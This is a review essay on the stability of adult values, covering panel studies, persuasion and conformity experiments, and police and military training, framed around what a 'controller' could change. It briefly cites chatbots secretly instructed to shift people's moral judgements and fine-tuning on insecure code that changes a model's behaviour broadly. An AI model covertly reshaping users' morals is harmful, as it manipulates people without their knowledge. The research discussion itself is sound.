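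$$\sqrt{1-0.77^2}\approx 0.64$$

The chance that such a person is below average by then is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{-0.77}{0.64}\right)\approx 0.11$$

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given point. So about one in nine of them would have crossed to the other side of the average. With a correlation of 0.69, it would be about one in six.

Some of this movement is measurement error. People misread questions or answer in an unusual mood, which lowers the correlation even if their values haven't changed. Bardi and colleagues cite correlations of around 0.90 for values measured a month apart. Few people's values change much in a month, so most of the shortfall from 1 is probably error. If 0.77 is a raw correlation and the questionnaire's reliability was about 0.90, the correlation between people's true scores is 0.77 divided by 0.90, or about 0.86. The chance of a true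 score falling from one standard deviation above average to below average is then about 5 per cent rather than 11.

The correction depends heavily on the reliability figure. Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024), in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, cite an average correlation of only 0.75 over six weeks. Dividing 0.77 by 0.75 gives more than 1, which is impossible for a correlation, so the questionnaire must have been more reliable than that for Vecchione's group. But measurement error could still account for much of the apparent change.

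Measurement error seems to matter even more in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022), which followed 1,599 people in the Netherlands through seven surveys between 2008 and 2020. They were aged 16 to 84 at the start. The correlations averaged 0.44 over the twelve years, which by the same arithmetic gives someone one standard deviation above average a roughly 30 per cent chance of ending up below it. But the average correlation was already down to 0.53 after the first year, and people are unlikely to have changed more in that year than in the next eleven.

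A better explanation is that the questions were noisy. Power, for instance, was measured by a single item, social recognition. If the noise was about equal in every survey, dividing one correlation by the other roughly cancels it out, and 0.44 divided by 0.53 is 0.83. This is only a rough estimate of how stable true scores were over the last eleven years, but it lowers the 30 per cent to about 7 per cent.

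Leijen and colleagues also compared how each person ranked nine values in 2008 and in 2020. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.61, but for a quarter of people it was below 0.47. Those people either changed their priorities a lot or answered carelessly. The youngest generation, born between 1980 and 1992, had the least stable values. Its members came to care more about benevolence, universalism, self-direction and security, and less about stimulation and power. Conformity, which the survey measured with the items "polite" and "obedient", did not change on average in any generation.

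Smallenbroek and Stanciu analysed the same Dutch survey differently. They used eleven years of responses from the 10,860 people aged 25 to 70 who had answered at least once before the pandemic. About half of the variation in scores lay within individuals over time, and they take this as evidence that adults' values change. That half also includes measurement error, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. Differences between people in how steadily their scores rose or fell accounted for only 1 to 2 per cent of the variation. Universalism changed fastest on average, rising by 0.021 standard deviations a year, or less than a quarter of a standard deviation over the whole period.

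The two Dutch analyses agree on much of what changed but not on why older and younger people differ. Leijen and colleagues attribute most of the difference to generation, and Smallenbroek and Stanciu to age. Since a person's age is the year of the survey minus their year of birth, eleven or twelve years of data may not be enough to separate the two effects.

### Changing averages in Germany

The German evidence covers longer periods. In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) used a panel of 1,209 peace activists and sympathisers, most of them highly educated, over 18 years and a panel of 19,566 people from the general population over 26 years. They conclude that values keep developing in adulthood, though more slowly than in youth, and they say this contradicts the consensus. All the values they measured changed up to age 40. With age, self-transcendence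 and conservation rose and self-enhancement fell.

This conclusion is about averages, so it is compatible with the high correlations that Vecchione and colleagues found. A whole generation can become more cautious while its most cautious members remain the most cautious. The general panel's conservation score consisted of how important people considered having children and a happy partnership, so a rise may show only that they had started families. However, the activists answered questions about social order, politeness and respect for tradition, and their conservation scores rose too.

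Age is only weakly related to what a person values. *Human Values Across the Lifespan* (Gvirtz, Montecchi and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from 80,814 people aged 18 to 75 who had taken an online quiz that matched them with Star Wars characters. The four broad groups of values explained about 4 per cent of the variation in age, the ten values about 10 per cent, and the twenty separate questions about 12 per cent. The models that used all twenty questions could pick the older of two people about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

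These figures would probably be higher with a longer questionnaire and an older group (the average participant was 27). Gvirtz and colleagues questioned each person only once, so the differences between age groups could come from ageing or from being born in a different generation. Either way, people of the same age differ from one another far more than the typical young adult differs from the typical pensioner.

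### The values people hold most strongly

Someone whose values had mostly changed could still refuse an order because of one value they held more strongly than the rest. The best evidence on whether strongly held values last longer comes from Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*. They surveyed 2,875 Australian adults, whose average age was 54, in 2017 and 2019. The survey divided Schwartz's ten values into twenty narrower ones, each of which appeared five times. People chose the most and least important value from each of 21 lists of five, so they could not call everything important.

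Lake and colleagues used quantile correlations. Unlike an ordinary correlation, which gives one figure for the whole group, these estimate how closely the two sets of scores are related at different levels of a value. They calculated them at seven points, from the 20th percentile (people who cared relatively little about the value) to the 80th (people who cared a lot). They did the same for personality traits in 2,424 of the participants. The table shows some of their results.

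| Value or trait | Ordinary correlation | At the 20th percentile | At the 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism: animals | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.95 |
| Tradition | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| Conformity: rules | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| Universalism: concern | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Power: resources | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| Benevolence: dependability | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Benevolence: caring | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
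| Trait: responsibility | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Trait: compassion | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

For 17 of the 20 values, stability tended to rise with importance. Values look much less stable than traits in the ordinary correlations, which averaged 0.55 for values and 0.75 for traits, but at the 80th percentile the averages were 0.77 for values and 0.74 for traits. Traits were about equally stable at every level, with a slight drop at the extremes.

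Lake and colleagues think acting on a value strengthens it. In their earlier research, the correlation between valuing tradition and behaving traditionally was 0.63 among people who valued tradition highly, and only 0.22 among those who valued it little. Someone who keeps acting on a value comes to see it as part of who they are, while a less important value can vary with mood and circumstances.

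This is the closest panel research has come to measuring core commitments, and on the whole it supports the idea that an employer would find them hard to shift. But people who valued caring and dependability highly were no more stable than people who valued them little, which is troubling because these values are closer to conscience than wealth or tradition are. The two security values did not clearly follow the pattern either. Lake and colleagues suggest that social norms press everyone to be kind and reliable, whatever their personal priorities. If they are right, these values depend partly on what other people expect, and an institution that controls whom someone spends time with can change those expectations.

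The measurements also don't directly test the claim that a person's highest values are the steadiest. Someone at the 80th percentile for valuing wealth cares about it more than most people do but may still rank it below kindness. Benevolence and security, the most important values in the group overall, broke the pattern.

The limits of the scale may explain some of this. If most people give a value a low score, the scores bunch together near the bottom, where small errors can change people's order. Scores near the top are further apart. For a value that most people rate highly, the bunching would be at the other end, which would fit the exceptions. Lake and colleagues found some similar results in the same group with ordinary rating scales, so the pattern probably doesn't come from one questionnaire, but it still needs a test with a different kind of measure.

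### Values that shift together

When a value does change, others tend to change with it. Bardi and colleagues explain why with the example of an employee whose boss asks for something objectionable. Complying satisfies the employee's conformity and security values, while refusing satisfies self-direction. Someone who had come to care more about both conformity and self-direction would keep facing this conflict and eventually have to give up one of the two values.

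They tested this in four groups: 811 secondary-school pupils in and around Germany over nine months, 129 British students over a year, another 119 over three months, and 135 Australian adults over two years. They subtracted each person's first score on every value from the second, then examined which changes went together. In all four groups the pattern largely matched Schwartz's circle. When one value rose, compatible values tended to rise slightly and opposed values tended to fall.

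The match was imperfect. Among the adults, for example, concern for equality and peace rose and fell slightly with security, which is not its neighbour on the circle. The two main axes also accounted for only about a third of the variation in the changes, so much of the change in each value was independent of the others or error.

Fine-tuning a model on insecure code also changes much more than the behaviour it targets, but the resemblance is limited. The human shifts were small and followed an orderly pattern, and nobody in these studies was trying to change a particular value, unlike in value-change experiments. If the pattern holds under pressure, an employer who made staff care more about obedience would also make them somewhat less independent and curious.

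Conflict among a person's values may also help start a change in them. In *Value Incoherence Precedes Value Change*, Daniel, Bardi and colleagues (2024) followed 7,126 children and adolescents in 13 groups. Those whose values fitted the usual circle poorly at the start showed more value change afterwards. The researchers chose young people because adults' values change so little, so nobody yet knows whether poorly matched values make an adult easier to influence.

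Upheaval is a better-documented cause of value change in adults. Bardi and colleagues asked the Australian group which major events had happened to them between the two surveys, and gave each event points, from 100 for the death of a spouse to 20 for a change of school. People with more points changed their values more, with a correlation of 0.25. Older people changed theirs less, but that correlation was weaker, at −0.15. Neither correlation is large, but they suggest that a settled life, which recruits and prisoners lack, keeps values stable at least as well as getting older does.

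Pop and David (2026), in *Do Values Change After Major Life Events?*, combined 35 studies and found an average change of about a third of a standard deviation. Results varied so much between studies that Pop and David warn against treating this as a general effect. The largest figure, 0.94 for the effect of war and terrorism on conservation values, came from only three groups. The combined figures are also positive for all four categories of values, including opposing ones, so they probably measure the size of the changes and not their direction. They are weak evidence that war makes people more conservative, and somewhat better evidence that it unsettles their values.

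### From general values to particular prohibitions

A controller would care whether a soldier will shoot a prisoner or an accountant will sign a false return, and a general score for benevolence or conformity is a poor guide to either. Even two questions about the same value can show opposite age differences. Gvirtz and colleagues found that respect was more important to older people and proper behaviour more important to younger ones, though both questions measure conformity.

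*Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood* (Thalmayer, Saucier and colleagues, 2019) examined values more closely tied to morality. It surveyed 864 American adults up to four times, a year apart, about materialism, self-interest and duties to others. Scores on its eight scales correlated at 0.69 to 0.82 over one year and 0.54 to 0.75 over three, and the averages barely changed. Belief in pure self-interest declined with age, but so slowly that a drop of one standard deviation would take an average person about 52 years.

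Their personality questionnaire also included a scale for honesty and propriety, with statements about misrepresenting the facts and never taking other people's things. Of all the measures in these panels, this scale comes closest to measuring particular prohibitions. Its scores correlated at 0.76 over one year and 0.68 over three, the lowest correlations among the six traits they measured. That is still fairly stable, but it does not suggest that people's sense of what they must not do is steadier than the rest of their character.

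All these figures come from what people report about themselves. *Rank-Order Consistency and Profile Stability of Self- and Informant-Reports of Personal Values* compared such reports with other people's descriptions of them over three years and found that the descriptions were no less stable. This makes it less likely that values only seem stable because people habitually describe themselves in the same flattering way, although friends can also keep an outdated view of someone.

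Dropout is a further problem for panel studies. Leijen and colleagues needed people who had completed all seven surveys, and only 24 per cent of those who answered in 2008 had done so. In Lake and colleagues' study, 7,453 people completed the first values survey and 2,875 remained for the last. At the start, those who stayed already cared more about rules, security and being dependable than those who left, and less about excitement, pleasure and power. Panels therefore lose many of the people who care least about following rules, who may well include some of those most likely to refuse an order. If the people who leave also change more than those who stay, the published correlations are too high.

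## Experiments that try to change adults' values and moral judgements

Psychologists have also tried to change people's values in experiments, mostly with students. Russo and colleagues reviewed 14 articles, published between 1998 and 2019, that reported 25 experiments based on Schwartz's theory. The number of participants ranged from 4 to 276. Most experiments were designed to make people care more about others, and nearly all produced a significant change, usually small to medium in size. Researchers often leave failed experiments unpublished, so such experiments probably work less well than the published results suggest. Researchers checked whether the change lasted in only two of the experiments, after four weeks in one and three months in the other.

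### Half an hour of exercises

In *Convincing Yourself to Care About Others*, Arieli, Grant and Sagiv (2014) ran three experiments with a total of 142 undergraduates, the last of which was the four-week test. In each experiment, half the students spent about 30 minutes on four exercises about benevolence. They read scientific evidence that caring for others is good for people and more common than most of us think. They went through a checklist of everyday kindnesses, such as giving a friend advice, and wrote about a time they had helped someone. Finally, they wrote an essay to persuade a panel of reviewers that benevolence matters. The other half did similar exercises about personality.

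Russo and colleagues report that the exercises raised concern for others by 0.53 standard deviations in the first experiment, which had 36 students, and helpful behaviour by 0.64 in the second. In the third, 58 students rated their values before the exercises and again four weeks later, and the effect was 0.43. If this is the gap between the two groups, the average student who did the exercises showed more concern for others than roughly 67 per cent of the comparison group. But with 29 students in each group, the standard error of the gap is about 0.27, so the true effect could be anywhere from roughly zero to 0.95.

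Benevolence may also be unusually easy to change. Most values were more stable in the people who held them most strongly, but benevolence was not, and Lake and colleagues suggest that this may be why the exercises worked. The exercises also encouraged a change that nearly everyone approves of, whereas an employer who wanted staff to care less about other people would have to encourage the opposite.

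Hirose ran the three-month test in Japan. Participants rated how important various values were to them, imagined achieving each one, and rated how much pleasure this would give them. When they rated the importance of the values again, the ratings rose. Three months later, the increase remained for only three values: protection of the environment, social justice and social order. Russo and colleagues suspect that politics helped these increases last, because Japanese institutions may have been stressing justice and order while the government expanded the armed forces. If so, the exercise started a change that people's surroundings sustained, and employers have a good deal of control over their staff's surroundings.

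### Bringing a value to mind and changing it

Bardi and Goodwin propose in *The Dual Route to Value Change* that values can change automatically, when something in the surroundings brings a value to mind, or through effort, when people consciously reconsider what matters to them. The benevolence exercises used both routes. The checklist and the memory of helping brought benevolence to mind and reminded students that they already acted on it, which made a low rating look inconsistent. The essay relied on self-persuasion, in which people come to believe arguments they had to think up themselves. Every student in the benevolence group did all four exercises, so the experiments cannot show which ones mattered.

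A value can come to mind more easily without becoming more important to a person. In one experiment that Russo and colleagues describe, students familiar with both Chinese and Western culture looked at ten pictures from one of the two cultures. The Western pictures raised their ratings of values such as independence and personal success by 0.40 standard deviations, and the Chinese pictures raised their ratings of social values by 0.43. Looking at ten pictures almost certainly did not change anyone's priorities for life, but the effects were nearly as large as the 0.53 from half an hour of exercises. The size of an immediate change is therefore a poor guide to whether it will last.

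A brief cue may be enough for a controller who only wants people to behave in a certain way. In another experiment, students cooperated more in a game after researchers drew their attention to concern for others. But such effects usually fade, so the controller has to keep repeating the cue. Daniel and colleagues likewise warn that a change in values may be short-lived and reversible.

Another explanation is that most people learn that equality or helpfulness is good without hearing a serious argument against it, so they have few reasons ready when someone challenges them. Just asking people to list their reasons for a value can change how important they think it is. In two experiments with 148 and 82 American students, Blankenship and Wegener found that students who read a message attacking equality then viewed equality less favourably and felt less sure of their opinion.

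In a study of 75 British students, Bernard and colleagues tested a defence against such attacks. Students who wrote down arguments for or against equality before reading an essay attacking it rated equality 0.57 standard deviations higher than a control group did. Rehearsing the reasons for a value therefore seems to make people harder to talk out of it, at least on the same day. This loosely resembles Anthropic's finding that training works better when it includes ethical reasons.

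The largest changes came from the longest experiment, in which four volunteers in China lived for 180 days in a sealed habitat that simulated a space mission. Their concern for people close to them rose by 2.08 standard deviations, their concern for people in general fell by 1.82, and they came to care less about power. This is very weak evidence because there were only four participants and no comparison group, but it was the only one of the 25 experiments that controlled where people lived and whom they met for months. It is also plausible that people shut in with three companions would come to care more about them and less about everyone else.

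### Torture and the unanimous group

Group pressure is closer to what staff experience in an institution. The torture experiment that Novak and Skitka cite is reported in *Opposing torture* (Aramovich, Lytle and Skitka, 2012). All the students opposed torture beforehand. Each exchanged views by computer with four fictitious group members, whom they expected to meet in person afterwards. In about half of the cases, all four supported torture, and in the rest, one of them slightly opposed it. Each student answered publicly, then privately after apparently disconnecting from the group.

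Of the 163 students in the analysis, 80 per cent expressed less opposition to torture than before, 17 per cent kept the same position and 2 per cent became more opposed. On a scale from −3 (strongly opposed) to 3 (strongly in favour), the average moved from −2.28 to −0.20, which is close to neutral.

Moral conviction still predicted resistance after Aramovich and colleagues allowed for how certain the students were, how much the issue mattered to them and whether their view was religious. But the effect, though statistically significant, was small. Each extra point of conviction, on a five-point scale, reduced the movement by 0.32 points, and conviction accounted for an additional 2 per cent of the variation in answers. The average conviction was 3.71. For a student who had the highest possible conviction, 5, and was average in other respects, the expected public answer is

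$$-0.20-0.32\times(5-3.71)\approx-0.61$$

Even this student would have given up nearly three-quarters of their original opposition. Novak and Skitka conclude from this study and others that moral convictions are "relatively uninfluenced by fellow group members". That seems too strong, because most of the students still retreated from their opposition, although conviction slowed them.

Students ended up 0.86 points more opposed to torture when one of the four invented group members slightly opposed it than when all four supported it. This single ally made as much difference as two and a half extra points of conviction would have. A workforce usually includes a few potential allies of this kind.

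The students' private answers averaged −0.23, almost the same as their public ones. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* (Capuano and Chekroun, 2024) lists the study as finding more conformity in public, but a gap of 0.03 is negligible. The private answers suggest that the students had changed their minds and were not merely avoiding an argument. However, they gave these answers moments after the public ones, when they still expected to meet the group, and they may have wanted to be consistent. Nobody asked them again a week later, and no students answered twice without pressure. Part of the shift may therefore have occurred because extreme answers are usually less extreme the second time.

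### Clear prohibitions and ambiguous cases

People hold on to clear prohibitions better. In *Online Moral Conformity*, Paruzel-Czachura, Wojciechowska and Bostyn (2023) put moral dilemmas to 120 adults in video meetings. Some participants answered alone, and others answered after four actors had all given the answer that most people reject. None of those who answered alone, but 15 per cent of those who answered after the actors, thought it acceptable to kill a healthy patient and give his organs to five others. The share who accepted sending a child into sexual exploitation to feed her family was zero in the first group and 17 per cent in the second. For ending a woman's life-saving dialysis to spare two other patients from nausea, the shares were 5 and 23 per cent.

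Pressure had a significant effect on only half of the eight dilemmas. In the worst cases, more than four-fifths of people still rejected the act after hearing four others approve of it. This experiment is much better evidence for the strength of conscience than the torture experiment, partly because it includes people who faced no pressure. But an organisation may need only a few willing people for a task, and a shift from none to 15 per cent could supply them.

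People conformed more often when a case was ambiguous. In *Moral conformity in a digital world*, Bocian, Gonidis and Everett (2024) asked 103 Polish students to judge at home whether the person in each of 20 short descriptions was mainly good or bad. Two weeks later, the students judged the same people aloud, after three actors had given the opposite answer. They reversed their private judgement 43 per cent of the time. The rate was 32 per cent when the person had hurt someone, for example by spanking a child with a spatula, and 52 per cent when the person had been unfair.

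Bocian and colleagues chose mild offences, and without a comparison group they could not tell how many judgements would have changed anyway. They repeated the experiment in virtual reality with 138 British students. The reversal rate was 30 per cent when the students believed that people controlled the other figures and 26 per cent when they believed that an AI did, which was not a statistically significant difference. So a controller might be able to use software to create a unanimous group, although the human actors were more effective.

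All these rates are of the same order as the 33 per cent that Capuano and Chekroun report from a recent repeat of Solomon Asch's experiment, in which people judge the length of lines after others give a wrong answer. Capuano and Chekroun also describe a German study in which students conformed less on moral questions than on questions of decency or social custom.

Neither the video meetings nor the Polish experiment included a private answer afterwards, so participants may have said only what the group wanted to hear. This seems likely in a case Capuano and Chekroun describe, where vegetarians and vegans tended to avoid signing a petition for vegan options after most people around them had refused. They presumably did not abandon their beliefs about animals within a few minutes. A controller may be satisfied with this kind of silence, but employees who keep their private opinion can still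 act on it later, among people who share it.

### Persuasion by chatbot

Chatbots make it easy to argue with many people individually, and some recent trials have tested whether the arguments had a lasting effect. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, asked 124 people to judge 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, the same people discussed each dilemma with a chatbot before judging it again. About half talked to a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that argued from fixed moral rules, and the rest to one that argued for whatever produced the most well-being overall.

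People moved towards their chatbot's view. Immediately after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their attachment to rules and by 0.98 in their attachment to good outcomes. When they judged the dilemmas alone two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73. These are large effects for conversations that averaged about two and a half exchanges per dilemma.

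The dilemmas were the same each time, so some people may have remembered their earlier conclusions without adopting a new principle. In a second experiment, the shift also affected people's views on social and political policies, so memory is less likely to be the whole explanation. Neither weighing outcomes nor refusing to break a rule is corrupt, but a controller might well prefer staff who weigh outcomes, because the controller can often decide what they hear about those outcomes.

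*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on persuasion that participants did not know about. At the University of Hong Kong, 53 people rated the immorality of acts, such as a manager promoting an undeserving relative, from 1 to 9. They then discussed some of these acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to argue for leniency if their rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. Among the 47 people who returned about two weeks later, the ratings that the chatbot had tried to lower fell from 7.48 to 6.98 straight after the conversation and were 6.81 at the follow-up.

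This design has a problem, because the chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale. High ratings tend to be lower the second time even if nobody argues with them. The average first rating was about 6.06, and Bocian and colleagues cite correlations of 0.6 to 0.7 between moral judgements made about a week apart. With a correlation of 0.65, ratings that averaged 7.48 would on average come back as

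$$6.06+0.65\times(7.48-6.06)\approx6.98$$

So most of the two-week change could have happened without any persuasion. Ratings of the acts discussed with a neutral chatbot hardly changed, but they had started near the middle of the scale, where little such movement would be expected. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses ruled this explanation out. A better design would choose the direction of persuasion at random.

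Participants' views on how severely to punish each act changed little and inconsistently, so the effect did not spread far. Participants also found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the neutral one, which Teng and colleagues take to mean that people did not notice the attempt to influence them. This is only indirect evidence, but if the researchers are right, adults can't always object to an attempt to change their values, because they may not notice it.

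Two other studies suggest that most of the effect of a conversation fades. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed a political issue with a chatbot for an average of nine minutes. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the immediate effect remained. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the effect of talking to an AI fell from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 by the follow-up. The effect of talking to a skilled human persuader fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable.

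Moral convictions may be harder to change than political opinions, and slower to return once changed, but no trial seems to have followed a change in adults' moral convictions for several months. The people in these studies mostly moved back towards their earlier views without any intervention, whereas a fine-tuned model's weights do not revert on their own.

### The shortage of harmful experiments

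Hardly any of these experiments tried to make people's values worse. The messages against equality were an exception, but the researchers measured their effect only once, immediately afterwards. Maio and colleagues came closest to a general method for changing values. They showed British students an invented ranking of their peers' values, gave them a short essay supporting the top-ranked values, and asked them to write about why their peers held those values. One group saw a ranking that put self-interest first. The students generally came to rate the top-ranked values higher and the opposing values lower, so the method that raises concern for others should also be able to reduce it.

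In almost all the experiments in the review, the researchers told participants the purpose of the study at the end. This is the decent thing to do, but it may undo the change that a longer study would need to measure. Russo and colleagues have ethical doubts even about making people think of their own death or keeping volunteers in a sealed habitat. An ethics committee is very unlikely to let anyone spend months teaching adults to tolerate cruelty and then wait a year to see whether the change lasted.

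The lack of successful attempts to corrupt adults is weak evidence that adults resist corruption, because psychologists have usually tested one or two mild methods, chosen beforehand, on people who were free to leave. Researchers who attack models instead search for whatever works best. Chatbots could narrow this gap, since *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* alone compared eight persuasion strategies. For now, the best evidence on sustained pressure comes from non-experimental settings such as police academies, armies and prison camps.

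## What police and military training does to recruits' values

Police forces and armies have authority over their recruits for months, whereas participants in a psychology experiment usually give an hour or two and can leave. The organisations also have a strong interest in changing recruits, because an officer who hesitates to make an arrest or obey an order is a problem for them. In Washington University in St. Louis' *Military service changes personality, makes vets less agreeable*, the psychologist Joshua Jackson calls military service one of the few situations in which someone else completely controls a person's daily actions. He says that somebody works from morning to night to break down the recruit's individuality and build something else in its place.

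Police officers and soldiers differ from the public in some of their values and attitudes, but training may not be the cause. An organisation can get staff with certain values by choosing people who already hold them (selection) or by changing people after they join (socialisation). Selection also occurs when people apply to organisations that suit them and leave those that don't.

### Police trainees, students and migrants

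Researchers have to question the same people at least twice to separate selection from socialisation. Selection probably explains why recruits differ from the public when they arrive, while socialisation probably explains any further change in the same direction if similar people outside the organisation do not show it. *Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions* (Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues, 2014) applied this approach to three groups of people going through life changes they had chosen.

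One group was trainees in an English police force. Of the 81 who answered at the start, 39 answered again nine months later. The first survey took place in the second week, when they had sworn an oath and received uniforms but had only been in classrooms. By the second survey, they had worked alongside experienced officers, spent time in places such as prisons and carried out some police duties, including arrests. Bardi and colleagues compared them with 912 British people of the same ages from a large European survey.

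They expected police work to suit people who value conformity and power and to frustrate people who value self-direction. The table gives the results for these values and two others. The middle column measures differences relative to how much a person's own ratings vary, and the last column uses points on a nine-point scale, so their sizes can't be compared.

| Value | Trainees compared with the public at entry | Trainees' change over nine months |
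|---|---|---|
| Conformity | +0.73 | −0.17 |
| Power | +0.56 | 0.00 |
| Self-direction | −0.21 | +0.10 |
| Universalism | −0.49 | −0.08 |
| Security | +0.12 | +0.17 |

All the differences at entry except the one for security were statistically significant, but none of the changes during training were. The trainees arrived with the expected values, and training did not noticeably strengthen them.

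With only 39 people, a real change could have gone unnoticed. The standard deviation of the conformity scores was 0.74 at the start and 0.82 at the end, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.66, so the standard error of the average change is

$$\frac{\sqrt{0.74^2+0.82^2-2\times0.66\times0.74\times0.82}}{\sqrt{39}}\approx0.10$$

The true change in conformity therefore probably lay between −0.38 and +0.04, so any increase was likely very small. The same calculation for power gives a range of about 0.39 points either way, or a third of a standard deviation, so the trainees may well have come to care more about power without the study detecting it.

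The evidence for selection also has weaknesses. Some of the gap between the trainees and the public may come from the questionnaires, because the trainees rated abstract values, whereas members of the public rated how much they resembled people in short descriptions. The trainees also answered in a police classroom soon after taking an oath, which could have brought duty and obedience to mind.

The student groups avoid both problems. Bardi and colleagues followed 131 psychology students and 65 business students at an English university from the start of their first year to the start of their third. At the start, the psychology students cared more than the business students about benevolence and universalism, and much less about power. The same differences appeared among 107 prospective psychology and business students 8 to 11 months before their courses began, so the courses cannot have caused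 them. Over the two years of the study, neither of the enrolled groups changed significantly on these values.

Some individuals did change. For example, psychology students who were considering a career in management by their third year had come to care more about power. But the study can't show whether the career plan caused this change or resulted from it.

Bardi and colleagues surveyed the third group, 151 Polish migrants to Britain, within three months of their arrival and twice more over the next 18 months. Compared with people of similar age in Poland, the migrants already cared more about self-direction and stimulation and less about power, security, conformity and tradition. The British differed from people in Poland in the same direction on all six values, although the migrants cared even less about power than the British did. After the migrants arrived, their overall value profile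 moved closer to that of British respondents, and the effect size of the difference fell from 0.31 to 0.16.

Only two individual values changed significantly. Self-direction became more important to the migrants than it was to the British, and power rose from a very low starting point towards the British level.

Bardi and colleagues conclude that values change when many parts of life change at once. A police trainee who values independence can still pursue it at home or with old friends, but a migrant has a new job, home, language and social circle. This is plausible and fits the Australian panel, in which people who had been through more upheaval changed their values more. However, the migrants were the largest group and the police trainees the smallest, so the study was more likely to detect change in the migrants. Nobody was trying to change the migrants' values, so their case shows the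 effect of new surroundings more than an employer's power to change values.

### Police culture and authoritarianism

Many older studies claim that police culture makes recruits more authoritarian. Most of them compared different people at different stages of a police career. In one, described by Bardi and colleagues, new recruits were more prejudiced against prisoners than other working adults, and officers with a year's training were more prejudiced still. Selection followed by socialisation could explain this pattern, but so could the trained officers having been more prejudiced from the beginning, or less prejudiced members of their intake having left.

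A British study by Colman and Gorman (1982) compared 48 police recruits and 36 probationary constables with 30 civilians of similar social background. Both police groups were more conservative and authoritarian than the civilians. Since the recruits already differed, police experience cannot explain the whole gap.

In *Joining the force*, Teufel, Kibbe and colleagues (2026) surveyed the same German police students three times during their first year, from their arrival up to their first experience in the field. They compared these students with first-year university students, who answered the same questions at the same times, and with a large sample of the German population. At the start, the police students trusted other people more than average and scored higher for honesty and humility. They also scored higher on social dominance orientation, which measures how far someone approves of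 some groups ranking above others.

During the year, the students' approval of hierarchy (social dominance orientation) rose further above the national average, while their trust, honesty and humility fell towards it. The fall may partly reflect flattering answers at the start, when the students had just won a place and wanted to make a good impression. That would not explain why social dominance orientation moved away from the average. Teufel and colleagues suggest that a hierarchical organisation and repeated stressful encounters may have shaped these attitudes.

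The recruits became less egalitarian, which supports part of the older claim. But they were more trusting than the public when they arrived, which does not fit the picture of a profession that attracts hostile people. *Trust the Police?* (2016) used experimental games and likewise reports that the German police attract trustworthy applicants.

Other German studies found the opposite for related attitudes. Kemme, Hanslmaier and Abdul-Rahman, in *Effects of selection and socialization within the police force on officers' attitudes*, compared 274 police students with 892 members of the public and found hardly any selection by attitude. Students who had been studying for longer were less authoritarian and less keen on punishment, although this was again a comparison between different people. *Xenophobic attitudes in German police officers* followed one group through three years of professional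 education that included training in intercultural competence, and the group's hostility to foreigners fell significantly. The effect of police education on recruits therefore varies, probably in part with what the organisation chooses to teach.

### German conscripts

Armies usually control more of a recruit's life than police colleges do. Until 2011, Germany required most young men to do military service, but conscientious objectors could do civilian service instead. Researchers could therefore compare men of the same age who had served in the army with those who had done civilian service.

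Jackson, Thoemmes and colleagues (2012), in *Military Training and Personality Trait Development*, tested young men before they left school and again afterwards. Those who chose the army were already less agreeable (less warm and cooperative), less anxious and less open to new experience. To estimate the effect of service itself, the researchers matched 241 soldiers with 628 civilians whose personalities had been similar beforehand. Fradera (2012), in *Be all you can be*, reports that service lasted nine months, including three of training, and the follow-up came two years after the first test.

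Agreeableness rose by 0.21 standard deviations in the soldiers and 0.32 in the matched civilians. The soldiers ended up less agreeable than the civilians, and the difference was still present five years after training. Young adults tend to become more agreeable, and military service seems to have slowed this change. Jackson and colleagues could not tell whether something in military life held the soldiers back or whether they missed experiences that helped the civilians to mature.

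Schult and Sparfeldt (2015), in *Compulsory Military Service and Personality Development*, found no such effect in a national panel. They compared 55 men who did military service with 74 who did civilian service between surveys in 2005 and 2009. Before service, the future soldiers were 0.33 standard deviations less agreeable than the civilian group, close to the 0.29 in the earlier study. The soldiers' average agreeableness then rose from 5.08 to 5.17 on a seven-point scale, while the civilians' fell from 5.38 to 5.20. Neither the changes nor the difference between them was statistically significant.

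The two studies' results may differ for several reasons. Schult and Sparfeldt's panel of 129 men is too small to detect a gap of 0.11 reliably, and its agreeableness scale had only three questions. The panel covered every German state and type of school, whereas Jackson and colleagues studied men from one state who were heading for university. Only Jackson and colleagues matched the soldiers with similar civilians. The panel's results are weak evidence against the idea that service reduces agreeableness, but they are too imprecise to refute it.

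Even if the effect is real, it concerns agreeableness, which is a personality trait and not a moral commitment. A disagreeable soldier may care less about a prisoner's suffering, but may also worry less about annoying an officer by refusing an order. So neither study shows whether service made the men more willing to do something they thought was wrong.

### The Argentine draft lottery

Argentina provides better evidence on how military service can affect people who did not choose it. For most of the twentieth century, a public lottery based on the last three digits of men's identity numbers decided who had to serve, usually for a year. Because the draw was random, the men called up should have had the same values on average, before serving, as those who were not.

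Ertola Navajas, López Villalba and colleagues (2020), in *The Long-Term Effect of Military Conscription on Personality and Beliefs*, surveyed 1,133 men decades after their call-up age. Service had made men more authoritarian, less tolerant and more likely to justify violence as a way to solve conflicts. They were also more likely to support coups against civilian governments. Only 6 per cent of the men invited completed the survey, which is a concern. However, the draft lottery had made 48.7 per cent of respondents eligible for service, close to the 47.7 per cent in the population, so former conscripts do not seem to have been especially likely to reply.

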